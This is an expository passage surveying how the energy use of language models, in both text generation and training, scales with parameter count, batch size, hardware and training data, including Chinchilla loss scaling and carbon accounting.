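*TokenPowerBench* (2025) found much slower growth. Going from 1 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama 3 family raised energy per token by a factor of only 7.3, an exponent of 0.47. The tests ran on a server with four H100s, far more hardware than a 1-billion-parameter model needs, which probably inflated the small model's figure and made the growth look slower. When Caravaca and colleagues ran several small models on different hardware, four A100s were usually the least efficient choice.

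On a home computer, the exponent falls between these results. Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, measured 18 models on an RTX 4060 Ti, running one prompt at a time. They used the compressed weights that a popular program for running models locally supplies by default. Qwen2.5 used 0.27 joules per token at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.48 at 7 billion, which gives an exponent of about 0.8.

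### A straight line by assumption

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* reports that energy per request rises roughly linearly with model size, but this is largely because of how it estimates energy. Its arithmetic term multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, a fixed operation count and a fixed energy per operation. The simplified version behind its per-token figures has no other inputs, so four 32-billion-parameter models all get the same result of 0.0998 joules per output token. The estimate also uses the training count of six operations per parameter per token instead of the two for inference, which makes the arithmetic term three times too large.

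Only the comparison with measured energy is evidence about real models. For four models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, the estimates in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* differ from the measurements of Caravaca and colleagues by 5% to 27%. However, the paper also uses measurements from the same study to set six adjustable numbers in its memory terms. Because of this overlap, and because only four models are compared, close agreement is weak evidence that the method would predict other models well.

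Measured energy rises from 0.0093 watt-hours at 8 billion parameters to 0.179 at 70 billion, an exponent of 1.37, so the measured values do not support a slope of 1 either. Different hardware may explain the steep rise. Caravaca and colleagues elsewhere list Llama 3 70B at 0.084 watt-hours on four H100s, less than half as much, though prompt lengths may also differ.

### Exceptions to the size order

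Some small models use as much energy as larger ones, or more. In the best-known case, from the Pythia family, Argerich and Patiño-Martínez found that the 1-billion-parameter model used less energy per token than the 410-million one, according to Zähl and colleagues. Pronk and Zhao found that the two models used roughly equal energy per request. Both studies point to depth as the reason, since the smaller model has 24 layers and the larger has 16. A chip has to finish one layer before it can start the next, so a deep, narrow model requires many small steps that can't run in parallel.

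The formula of Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues partly fits this explanation. Its decode terms grow with width times the number of layers. The 1-billion-parameter model is twice as wide as the 410-million-parameter model but has two-thirds as many layers, so the product is only a third larger. That would narrow the gap but not reverse it.

Similarly, Caravaca and colleagues found that OPT 2.7B used more than twice as much energy as Gemma 2B on the same chip, though Gemma has nearly as many parameters. OPT has 32 layers, compared with Gemma's 18, and Gemma keeps about a fifth of its parameters in the embedding table.

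Phi-4-mini looks like another exception. On the RTX 4060 Ti it used 1.45 joules per token, compared with about 1.2 for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. Phi-4-mini is larger, at 3.8 billion parameters, but Phi-3-mini is the same size and used 1.20. Zähl and colleagues suggest that design features of Phi-4 are responsible.

Their own data point to the length of the answers instead. Dividing each model's average power by its generation speed gives the approximate energy of decode alone, which is 1.07 joules per token for Phi-4-mini and 1.10 for Phi-3-mini. The rest of the energy goes into reading the prompt and other work for each request. Judging by its energy per prompt, Phi-4-mini's answers were less than half as long as Phi-3-mini's, so it spread this remaining energy over fewer tokens. During decode, Phi-4-mini used about 17% more energy per token than the two 3-billion-parameter models, roughly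 as expected from its size.

Memory limits can produce even larger gaps. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Gemma 4 E2B, which has an effective size of 2 billion parameters, on an RTX 5090. Their answers were almost the same length, but the larger model used 23 times as much energy, though it is nominally only six times the size. At two bytes per weight, a 12-billion-parameter model fills about 24 of the GPU's 32 gigabytes of memory, so it probably had much less room for caches and ran in smaller batches.

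### Total and active parameters

Neither total nor active parameter count reliably predicts a mixture-of-experts model's energy use on its own. *Where Do the Joules Go?* covers 46 generative AI models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 chips, and compares model sizes with each model at its most efficient setting. On B200s, the dense Qwen3 32B used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. If energy were proportional to active parameters, the dense model would have used about ten times as much. The paper also finds that the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used more energy than the dense 32B model, although it has only 22 billion active parameters.

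The energy advantage of mixture-of-experts models also depends on batch size. With 32 requests at a time, Wang and colleagues measured 0.29 joules per token for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3 30B-A3B and 0.52 for the dense 32-billion-parameter model, only 1.8 times as much. The dense 8-billion-parameter model used half as much energy as Qwen3 30B-A3B, despite having more than twice as many active parameters. Interpolating between the two dense models gives an estimate that Qwen3 30B-A3B used as much energy as a dense model of about 17 billion parameters would.

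The routing of tokens to experts explains why. Each layer of this model has 128 experts and uses 8 for each token. If the choices were random, the chance that a batch of 32 tokens would leave a given expert unused is (1 − 8/128)³², or about 13%. The chip would have to read about 87% of the experts at every step, with each expert serving two tokens on average. It therefore reads almost as many weights as it would for a dense model of the same total size, and the energy savings come mainly from doing less arithmetic.

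With a single request, the chip reads only the active weights, so the active parameter count should be a better guide to energy use than the total count. In very large batches, many tokens share each expert, and arithmetic, which also depends on active parameters, becomes more important. At batch sizes in between, the total count matters more. The total count also always determines how much memory the weights take up, and so how much is left for caches.

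Caravaca and colleagues measured the same pattern on a smaller scale, using one H100. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which has 14.3 billion total parameters, used 52% as much energy as the dense Qwen1.5 14B with one prompt and 64% as much in batches. Both figures are well above 19%, the share of its parameters that are active, because some of the energy use does not shrink with the number of active weights.

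Measurements of Mixtral 8x7B's energy use differ between studies. The model has 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. In *TokenPowerBench*, it used about as much energy per token as a dense 8-billion-parameter model. Caravaca and colleagues found that it used almost twice as much energy as Llama 2 13B. In their test, Mixtral needed two A100s and Llama 2 needed only one, whereas *TokenPowerBench* ran all its models on the same four-chip server.

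### Splitting a model over several processors

When several chips share a model, they exchange intermediate results at every layer and draw power while they wait for one another. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3 14B, which fits on one H100, on one, two and four of them with 32 requests each time. Total power rose from 0.55 kilowatts on one chip to 1.05 on two and 1.75 on four, while the time to complete a round of requests fell from 6.9 seconds to 4.2 and 2.8. Multiplying power by time gives about 16% more energy per round on two chips than on one, and about 29% more on four. The comparison is slightly uneven because the single chip ran with a lower power limit.

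Adding chips can also save energy by making room for larger batches. In a test in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, GPT-OSS 120B could serve at most 64 requests at a time on one GPU. On two, it could serve 2,048 and used less energy per token. At equal batch sizes, the second GPU sped up answers but increased energy use. Caravaca and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B on two A100s, where its weights left memory for the caches of only about 18,000 tokens. Its energy use rose above the straight line that shorter versions of the model had followed.

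The power law from the 21 single-chip models gives an idea of how much extra energy it takes to split a model across chips. Seven other dense models in the same study, with 30 to 406 billion parameters, ran on 2 to 16 H100s, and all used more energy than the law predicts. Llama 3.1 405B used 16% more, Llama 3 70B 20% more and Qwen2.5 72B 21% more. The four older models with multi-head attention used 37% to 59% more, but models of this type already used more than predicted on a single chip. The law was thus fairly accurate for the newer designs, even at twelve times the size of the largest model it was fitted to.

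Large mixture-of-experts models used more energy. DeepSeek-V3, which has about 37 billion active parameters, used 0.69 watt-hours per prompt on 32 A100s, almost twice as much as Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s, partly because the A100s are older chips. Energy per prompt also depends heavily on load. When all the chips served a single user, one prompt took 57 watt-hours with DeepSeek-V3 and 22 with Llama 3.1 405B.

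### Closed models

The companies behind Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude do not disclose the parameter counts of their current main models, so energy figures for these models cannot be used to test a law about size. Elsworth and colleagues reported in August 2025 that the median Gemini prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, counting the whole data centre. The chips accounted for 0.14 watt-hours of this, or about 500 joules. Without the length of the median answer, the energy per token is also uncertain. The chips would use 2.5 joules per token for an answer of 200 tokens and 0.5 for one of 1,000.

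Oviedo, Lavista Ferres and colleagues (2026), in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for the largest models in efficient, large-scale use. The middle half of their estimates runs from 0.16 to 0.60. They calculated energy from the number of tokens a server can generate per second and did not meter a commercial service. An earlier version, *Energy Use of AI Inference*, counts the energy used by a server with H100s at realistic utilisation, plus the data centre's overhead. The median is close to Google's measurement, but this agreement is for a typical query and doesn't show how energy changes with model size.

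The September 2026 version of Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses a newer method that tries to estimate each closed model's energy use separately. It matches a closed model to the open models with the closest observed performance, then estimates energy per token from their measured power. Its test data cover more than 2,400 runs. The estimates include energy for the host server, idle capacity, cooling and power distribution, with a default PUE of 1.45. The dashboard assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so the comparison leaves out differences in how much each model writes. The main uncertainty is whether a closed model resembles the open models it is matched to, because two models can generate text at the same speed with different parameter counts, chips or batch sizes.

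### Exponents and the three tests

The table shows how energy use grows with model size for dense models. The numerical exponents were calculated from the published measurements, and most of them compare only two model sizes.

| Source | Models | Hardware and load | Boundary | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caravaca and colleagues | 21 models, 2.6B to 33B | one H100, batches | GPU | 0.84 |
| Caravaca and colleagues | 18 of the same models | one H100, one prompt | GPU | 0.78 |
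| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B to 32B | one A100, H100 or H200, 32 requests | GPU | 0.95 |
| Pronk and Zhao | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | two RTX 3090s, 100 requests | GPU | close to linear, no figure |
| *TokenPowerBench* | Llama 3, 1B to 70B | server with four H100s | total energy | 0.47 |
| Zähl and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | one RTX 4060 Ti, one prompt | GPU | about 0.8 |

Measured energy roughly follows a power law in parameter count. On a single type of chip, the 21-model fit is typically off by about 30%, and its errors depend on the model's type of attention. The exponent also tends to be lower for small models than for large ones, so a value fitted to one range of sizes may not apply to another.

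For larger models on H100s that were left out of the fit, the extrapolation came within about 20% for recent dense designs but was off by up to 59% for older ones. That is good enough for a rough estimate, but more accurate predictions, such as the one for Qwen2.5 14B with an error of 10.5%, required details of the architecture, hardware and workload. No study here shows that parameter count alone predicts the energy use of mixture-of-experts models.

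The ranking of models by energy use carries over between chips better than any formula does. Yang and Armour ran the same models on several GPU platforms under full load. Energy on one platform was between 0.5 and 2.2 times that on another, but the models ranked almost identically (rank correlation 0.99). Within one model family, the exponent relating energy to model size also seems fairly stable across chips. Wang and colleagues found that from Qwen3 8B to 32B, the time to complete a round of requests grew with an exponent of 0.92 on the A100 and 0.88 on the H200, while power changed little. The multiplier in that relationship is much less stable. *Where Do the Joules Go?* compared B200s with H100s at the same limits on response time. The B200 used 35% less energy in the median case, but results ranged from 82% less to 53% more.

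## Energy used in training

Training processes far more tokens per fetch of the weights than text generation does. *Apertus* (2025), a report on two open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, gives a batch size of 16.8 million tokens for the larger one. With batches this large, arithmetic takes most of the chip's time, so the number of operations is a better guide to energy use than it is in text generation. The 70-billion-parameter model processed 723 tokens per second on each GPU. At the 560 watts per GPU that *Apertus* assumes, each token took 0.77 joules. That is about 1.5 times the 0.52 joules that Qwen3 32B used per generated token in the tests by Wang and colleagues, although training the Apertus model takes more than six times as many operations per token.

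### From operations to watt-hours

Two steps turn the operation count of a training run, 6ND for N parameters and D tokens, into energy:

energy = 6ND ÷ operations per joule × PUE

operations per joule = utilisation × peak speed ÷ power

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into training the model. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, calculate it as tokens per second times operations per token, divided by the chip's peak operations per second. Monitoring software uses the term "GPU utilisation" for the share of time the chip is busy, which can include time spent waiting for data. On one AMD chip, the share of time busy stayed at 100% in every test, while the share of peak speed rose from about 1% to tens of percent.

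For a worked example, suppose a developer trains on H100s that run at 40% utilisation and draw 650 watts each, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.1. At the H100's peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second, that gives 0.4 × 989.5 ÷ 650 = 0.61 trillion operations per joule. Training on 15 trillion tokens then takes:

| | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (6ND) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
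| GPU energy | 0.33 GWh | 2.9 GWh |
| With data-centre overhead | 0.36 GWh | 3.2 GWh |

*Apertus* provides a check on the example, because its larger model also has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The report gives the training compute as 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, 7% more than the 6ND rule gives. The training speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU implies a utilisation of about 33%, if the GPUs have the same peak speed as an H100. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, or 3.4 GWh at 560 watts per GPU. The example's figure of 2.9 GWh is 14% lower.

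The published figure, however, is 5 GWh. It assumes 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, to allow for overheads such as failures, restarts and slow early stretches, which use energy but don't appear in the operation count. The figure is estimated from assumed power rather than measured, and it covers only the modules that hold the GPUs and their companion processors.

After a training run, developers can estimate its energy use without counting operations. *LLaMA* (2023), the report on Meta's first Llama models, multiplies GPU-hours by power per GPU and by PUE. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, point out that the Llama reports assumed GPUs always ran at full rated power. When they measured a server training their own OLMo 2 7B, its H100s averaged just over 600 watts each, below their rated 700,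 and about 100 watts while saving a copy of the model. They also found that the 813 trial runs before the final ones used 459 MWh, about half the 913 MWh used by the final runs.

### Why communication lowers utilisation

A 70-billion-parameter model does not fit on one GPU during training, and one GPU would take centuries to train it, so developers spread the work over hundreds or thousands of GPUs. In a common method, fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores a slice of the weights and works on its own share of the text. The GPUs collect the missing slices from one another before they calculate, and afterwards they exchange the corrections to the weights. Much of this exchange can happen during the calculation, but the arithmetic units sit idle when the exchange takes longer.

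Adding GPUs lengthens the communication between them without giving each GPU more arithmetic to do while it communicates. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 2,048 H100s. Above 128 GPUs, communication took longer than the arithmetic it overlapped with, so the GPUs had to wait. Between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, each GPU's speed fell by 37% but its power fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so each token took about 50% more energy.

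Larger models give each GPU more arithmetic to do, but they also have more weights to exchange. Fernandez and colleagues found that waiting time grew and utilisation fell as models grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters, even with the best division of work for each size. Faster chips also make waiting more likely. The H100 does arithmetic more than three times as fast as the A100, but its memory and the links between chips are only about 50% faster, and utilisation dropped from 60% on the A100 to 41% on the H100. At the chips' rated power, peak operations per joule rose by 81%, but the operations per joule achieved in training rose by only 24%.

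Better software can recover some of the loss. On 2,048 GPUs, Fernandez and colleagues also used tensor parallelism, which divides each matrix among a small group of GPUs. Training became 53% faster while each GPU drew 30 watts more, so energy per token fell by roughly 30%. After months of tuning, the Apertus team trained on 4,096 GPUs with each GPU running at least 80% as fast as it did in a 32-GPU run.

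Low utilisation wastes energy because a large part of a chip's power does not depend on how much it calculates. Enskat and Wiesner ran almost 3,000 training tests on six types of GPU, one GPU at a time. When arithmetic was the limit, power rose linearly with utilisation U, as P₀ + s × U, where P₀ and s depend on the chip. Energy per operation is then proportional to P₀/U + s, so it rises as utilisation falls. With one line per GPU type, the average error was 3.5% to 13.7%. At a batch size of 1, memory became the limit and the linear relationship no longer held. Utilisation was below 1.3%, compared with 28% to 44% at a batch size of 128, but the chips still drew about 60% as much power, so each operation took at least ten times as much energy.

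### Why training energy can grow as N²

Energy per generated token grows with parameter count to a power of about 1 or less. Training energy can grow much faster, because developers often train larger models on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D should grow in roughly equal proportion to get the lowest loss from a given number of operations. Training takes about 6ND operations, so if D is a fixed multiple of N, say 20N, it takes about 120N². At constant operations per joule, a model ten times larger then takes a hundred times the energy to train.

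With the same hardware assumptions as before, the two training plans compare as follows:

| Training tokens | 8B model | 70B model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per parameter | 3.9 MWh | 295 MWh | 77 times |
| 15 trillion for both | 361 MWh | 3,160 MWh | 8.8 times |

Energy per generated token would grow about sixfold between the same two sizes, according to the power law fitted to the measurements of Caravaca and colleagues. The amount of training text changes the 8-billion-parameter model's training energy by a factor of 94, far more than any hardware difference described so far. Many developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. The exponent of 2 applies when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, so a collection of released models need not follow it.

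The table below shows how closely energy use tracked the operation count in Morrison and colleagues' OLMo training runs. Its last column divides the operation count, 6ND, by the energy used, including data-centre overhead. The results are approximate because the model sizes are rounded.

| Model | Tokens | Energy | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 20M | 1.7 trillion | 0.8 MWh | 0.07 trillion |
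| OLMo 150M | 1.7 trillion | 2.4 MWh | 0.18 trillion |
| OLMo 700M | 1.7 trillion | 8 MWh | 0.25 trillion |
| OLMo 1B | 3 trillion | 30 MWh | 0.17 trillion |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | 157 MWh | 0.30 trillion |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.6 trillion | 288 MWh | 0.42 trillion |

(Morrison and colleagues list 230 MWh for the largest model, but their carbon and water figures for it both imply 288.)

In a power law fitted to these six runs and two more, at 60 and 300 million parameters, energy rises as the number of operations to the power 0.82. If the exponent were 1, the last column would be constant. Very small models probably cannot keep an H100 busy, so they use more energy per operation. Over this range, raising tokens in proportion to parameters would increase energy as the number of parameters to the power 1.64. The comparison is not controlled, because the largest model was trained in a different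 data centre.

OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters, used 10.8 MWh per trillion tokens. The dense 1-billion-parameter model used 10 MWh, and OLMo 2 7B used 39 MWh. The active parameter count predicts energy use better in training than in text generation, because a training batch is large enough for every expert to process many tokens.

### CarbonScaling

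*Carbon Scaling* (Jiang and Chen, August 2025) connected a scaling law for loss to the carbon emissions of training. Its tool, CarbonScaling, uses fixed rules to derive the number of layers, experts and parameters from a model's width, and sets the training data at 20 tokens per parameter. It calculates the expected loss with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues.

The program then looks for a way to train the model within three months. It starts with the number of GPUs that would be enough at peak speed and adds more until a simulated run meets the deadline. For each number of GPUs, it tries different ways of dividing the data, matrices, layers and experts among them, and keeps the fastest. Jiang and Chen calculate emissions from the simulated training time and utilisation.

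Researchers found that loss still falls as a power of carbon emissions, with nearly the same exponent as in an ideal case where every GPU runs at peak speed and manufacturing emits nothing. On Nvidia's B100, emissions were about two to five times the ideal. The gap widened for larger models because more communication between GPUs lowered utilisation. Dividing work poorly among the GPUs added more carbon than manufacturing did.

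The small change in exponent is consistent with the large gap. If the ratio to the ideal rose from 2 to 5 while the number of operations grew ten-million-fold, emissions would grow as operations to the power 1.06 instead of 1.

Newer GPUs lowered total emissions at every model size Jiang and Chen compared, but each generation helped less than the one before. For models above about 10¹⁴ parameters, a hundred times the size of Mistral Large 4, faster future chips brought little benefit because they were idle so much of the time. Larger training batches helped at that scale but made almost no difference for smaller models.

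These results are weaker evidence for a law than they might seem, because CarbonScaling takes the power law in loss as an input. Its output would therefore also follow a power law unless hardware efficiency changed drastically with size. Jiang and Chen checked parts of the tool against A100 data, with an R² of 0.80 for utilisation in training and 0.87 for power in matrix multiplications. They did not compare the tool's totals with the energy used in any complete training run.

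### Operational and embodied carbon

Operational carbon comes from generating the electricity that training uses. It equals the energy used, including data-centre overhead, times the local grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour. Embodied carbon comes from manufacturing the hardware. Analysts usually spread it over the hardware's expected life and assign each training run a share based on the hours it uses the hardware. Slower training therefore raises both, even if the number of operations stays the same.

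Morrison and colleagues assumed that manufacturing a GPU emits 463 kilograms of CO₂-equivalent and that the GPU lasts four years, which comes to 0.013 kilograms per GPU-hour. They therefore estimated that manufacturing accounted for 22 of the 493 tonnes of emissions their models caused, or about 4%. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates that manufacturing accounted for 20% of emissions for GPT-4 and nearly all of the metal depletion. Such shares are uncertain because, as Morrison and colleagues stress, Nvidia does not publish manufacturing emissions for its GPUs.

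The electricity grid can affect a model's carbon emissions more than its hardware or size does. The Apertus models were trained at a Swiss centre that runs entirely on hydropower. The 5 GWh estimate and Morrison and colleagues' rate for manufacturing emissions put the 70-billion-parameter model's embodied carbon at about 115 tonnes, most of its total. On the Texas grid that powered most OLMo runs, the same electricity would have added about 1,660 tonnes. A law that relates model size to carbon therefore holds only for a given electricity supply.

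### A fitted model of fine-tuning energy

*The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning*, from June 2026, fits a formula for energy use to measurements instead of deriving it from the operation count. The measurements come from fine-tuning variants of BERT, an older Google model that classifies text. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a particular task. The experiments covered 410 configurations, which differed in number of layers, width and other design features, and ran on a server with eight RTX 2080 Ti consumer GPUs.

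*The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* builds on the roofline model, in which either arithmetic or memory traffic limits a chip's speed, whichever takes longer. The fitted formula is

E = e⁻¹⁰·⁵² × C⁰·²⁰ × M⁰·¹⁰ × η⁻¹·⁰⁶ × Ψ

C is the number of operations, and M, a stand-in for memory traffic, is batch size × text length × width × layers. Parallel efficiency, η, is the speedup from using several GPUs divided by the number of GPUs. Ψ is a constant for each method of dividing the work.

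The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of energy, compared with 78% for a version with only C and M. Adding the other terms reduced the typical error by 19%, from 0.48 to 0.38. The paper gives these errors in kilowatt-hours, but the runs used at most about 0.1 kilowatt-hours, so the errors must be in the natural logarithm of energy. An error of 0.38 means predictions are typically off by a factor of almost 1.5.

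By this formula, doubling the operations raises energy use by only 15%. The paper's theory predicts an exponent between 0.5 and 1 when fixed overhead is negligible, which it probably was not in runs this small. The efficiency term is also hard to interpret, because the fitted curve for tensor parallelism gives a speedup of 5.2 on a single GPU, where the speedup should be 1.

The direct comparisons are more reliable. Training on one GPU was slowest but used the least energy. Going from two GPUs to four shortened training but used more energy. Fully sharded data parallelism used less energy than tensor parallelism on the same number of GPUs, and the difference grew with model size. Fernandez and colleagues found that adding tensor parallelism saved energy on 2,048 GPUs, so the better method depends on cluster size.

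The formula does not hold for large models. For GPT-3, it gives 17 MWh with fully sharded data parallelism and 696 MWh with tensor parallelism, while the reported figure is 1,287 MWh. The first estimate is too low by a factor of 74, although the paper presents both as order-of-magnitude checks.

### An inherited law

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, expresses training energy as compute divided by efficiency, and splits efficiency into contributions from chips, number formats, model design and software. This equation is true by definition, but it matches the evidence. The number of operations follows from the model's structure and training data, while the operations per joule have to be measured and keep changing. Peak operations per joule at rated power rose about sixfold over four generations of Nvidia chips, from the V100 to the B100. Achieved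 operations per joule ranged from 0.07 trillion for the smallest OLMo model to 0.58 trillion for Apertus 70B.

Training energy thus follows the compute law, with a coefficient that depends on hardware and software. Energy is nearly proportional to compute when the chips stay equally busy. It rises more slowly than compute among models too small to keep a chip fully busy, and may rise slightly faster among very large models, whose chips spend more time communicating. None of these studies fitted a law to the energy of complete training runs and then used it to predict a larger run left out of the fit. To forecast the energy of a planned run, a developer can measure speed and power in a short test on the intended cluster and calculate the number of operations as 6ND. The forecast also needs an allowance for failures and other overheads, which raised the Apertus estimate by almost half.

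## How loss and task accuracy change with size

The number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D largely determine both a model's loss (its error in predicting unseen text) and its training energy. Combining the two relations gives the energy, in megawatt-hours, needed to reach a lower loss. The energy needed to reach a higher accuracy is harder to calculate, because the curve relating accuracy to loss differs between tasks.

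### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 dense models, with 44 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the resulting losses with a sum, now usually called the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size with unlimited training text. It remains because text is partly unpredictable. For example, thousands of place names can follow the words "My sister lives in", and no amount of training would let a model reliably predict which one comes next. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from limited training text. Both terms shrink as power laws, but the total loss does not follow a power law because it includes the constant E, so its curve flattens as it approaches E.

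Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the five constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), using data they reconstructed from a chart in the original paper. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives their result as

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The examples below and in later sections use these constants. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens, the size term is 0.173 and the data term is 0.166, which gives a loss of 2.157 nats per token. Of this, 0.340 is reducible loss, the part above E. At this loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens is about 11.6%. At a loss of E, it would be 16.2%.

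Doubling N multiplies the size term by 2^−0.3478, or 0.786. With the training text unchanged, the example's loss falls from 2.157 to 2.120, a drop of 1.7%. If the developer also doubles the training text, the data term falls by 22% and the loss falls to 2.082, 3.4% below the starting point.

These drops are smaller than the 5% per doubling that follows from Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. Their law has no constant term E and assumes ample training text. Under the same assumption, the Chinchilla formula gives a drop of 6.5% when a model grows from 100 to 200 million parameters, 3.5% from 1 to 2 billion and 1.9% from 8 to 16 billion. A single power law could approximate this flattening curve over the small models of 2020.

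### Dividing a training budget

For a fixed number of operations C = 6ND, a larger model leaves room for less training text. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At that point, a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in text lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D gives

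N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). With the constants above, G is about 0.12, and the best N grows as C^0.513 and the best D as C^0.487. For the 5.76 × 10²³ operations that went into Gopher, the formula recommends 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens.

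In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended a very different split, with N growing as C^0.73. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text. Gopher had about one token per parameter. Researchers have since traced part of the disagreement to the embedding table, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of N. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Pearce and Song in which including the table raised the fitted exponent α from 0.135 to 0.366. Omitting the table lowers the parameter counts of small models most, so it changes the slope of the curve as well as its height.

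For a fixed amount of training compute, loss changes little near the optimal model size. The example model, with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, is almost exactly compute-optimal. Training a model half its size on twice the text takes the same number of operations and ends with a loss of 2.167 instead of 2.157, an increase of 0.5%. However, the power law fitted earlier to the measurements of Caravaca and colleagues implies that the smaller model uses 44% less energy per generated token. The term "compute-optimal" doesn't cover this saving because it refers only to training.

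Qwen3 8B is far from compute-optimal, with 4,500 training tokens per parameter. Its predicted loss under the formula is 2.01. A compute-optimal model trained with the same number of operations would have 127 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.95. The Qwen Team gave up a predicted 0.07 nats for a model one sixteenth the size. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula's constants were fitted to models trained on different text and on far fewer tokens than Qwen3 8B's 36 trillion.

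### How firm the constants are

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, two of which gave exponents close to 0.5 for N. The third, fitting the formula, gave constants of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and implied that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have only 40 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues found that these published constants fit the reconstructed data poorly. They also calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs. With their corrected constants, all three methods agree.

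Schaeffer and colleagues tested another weakness, the parameter counts. The counts that Hoffmann and colleagues published for 50 models all differed from those given by a standard formula, by up to 15.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the fit with each of three versions of the counts, and the optimal ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed A but not α. Adding the same number to every count did change α, which rose from 0.199 to 0.481 as the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million. This is an extreme test, since the smallest model has only 42 million parameters, but it explains why the treatment of the embedding table could mislead researchers in 2020.

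In *Neural Scaling Universality*, a theory-based refit from June 2026, Liu and Gore argue that the exponents are the same for a wide range of language models and training texts. In their account, loss falls as the inverse of a model's width and the inverse of its depth. N grows as width² × depth, so the size term for a well-proportioned model has an exponent of 1/3. They also derive an exponent of 1/3 for the data term from how a model learns to give high probability to a few likely tokens. Together, these exponents imply that the best N grows as C^0.5.

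To test this, Liu and Gore sorted 235 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs into groups of similar compute and found the best model size in each. Seven groups gave usable results, and across them the best model size N grows with compute C as C^0.51. The same procedure on Farseer, a separate collection of training runs, gave C^0.52. When they let the exponents vary freely on the Farseer runs, α was 0.30 and β was 0.35. Other researchers instead trace the exponents to regularities in language. One such analysis predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the data term, which Liu and Gore accept as a description of early training.

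The exponents are better established than the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Liu and Gore get 21 tokens per parameter for Farseer, 36 for Chinchilla and 60 ± 38 for the Pythia models. The Chinchilla figure also depends on the form of the equation. Their simpler fit to the same 235 runs, which uses the parameter count N instead of width and depth, implies a ratio of 24. The largest runs in their Chinchilla analysis took under 10²² operations, about 300 times fewer than training Qwen3 8B.

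### The energy price of a lower loss

Doubling both N and D quadruples the training energy if the chips perform the same number of operations per joule. The table starts from the example model and uses the hardware assumptions from the section on training energy.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training energy | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 3.9 MWh | 2.157 | |
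| 16 billion | 320 billion | 15 MWh | 2.082 | −0.074 |
| 32 billion | 640 billion | 62 MWh | 2.024 | −0.058 |
| 64 billion | 1.28 trillion | 247 MWh | 1.979 | −0.045 |
| 128 billion | 2.56 trillion | 986 MWh | 1.944 | −0.035 |

Each step takes four times the energy and removes 22% of the remaining reducible loss. Reducible loss therefore falls as training energy to the power −0.178, and halving it takes about 49 times the energy. If both exponents were 1/3, as Liu and Gore propose, halving it would take 64 times the energy.

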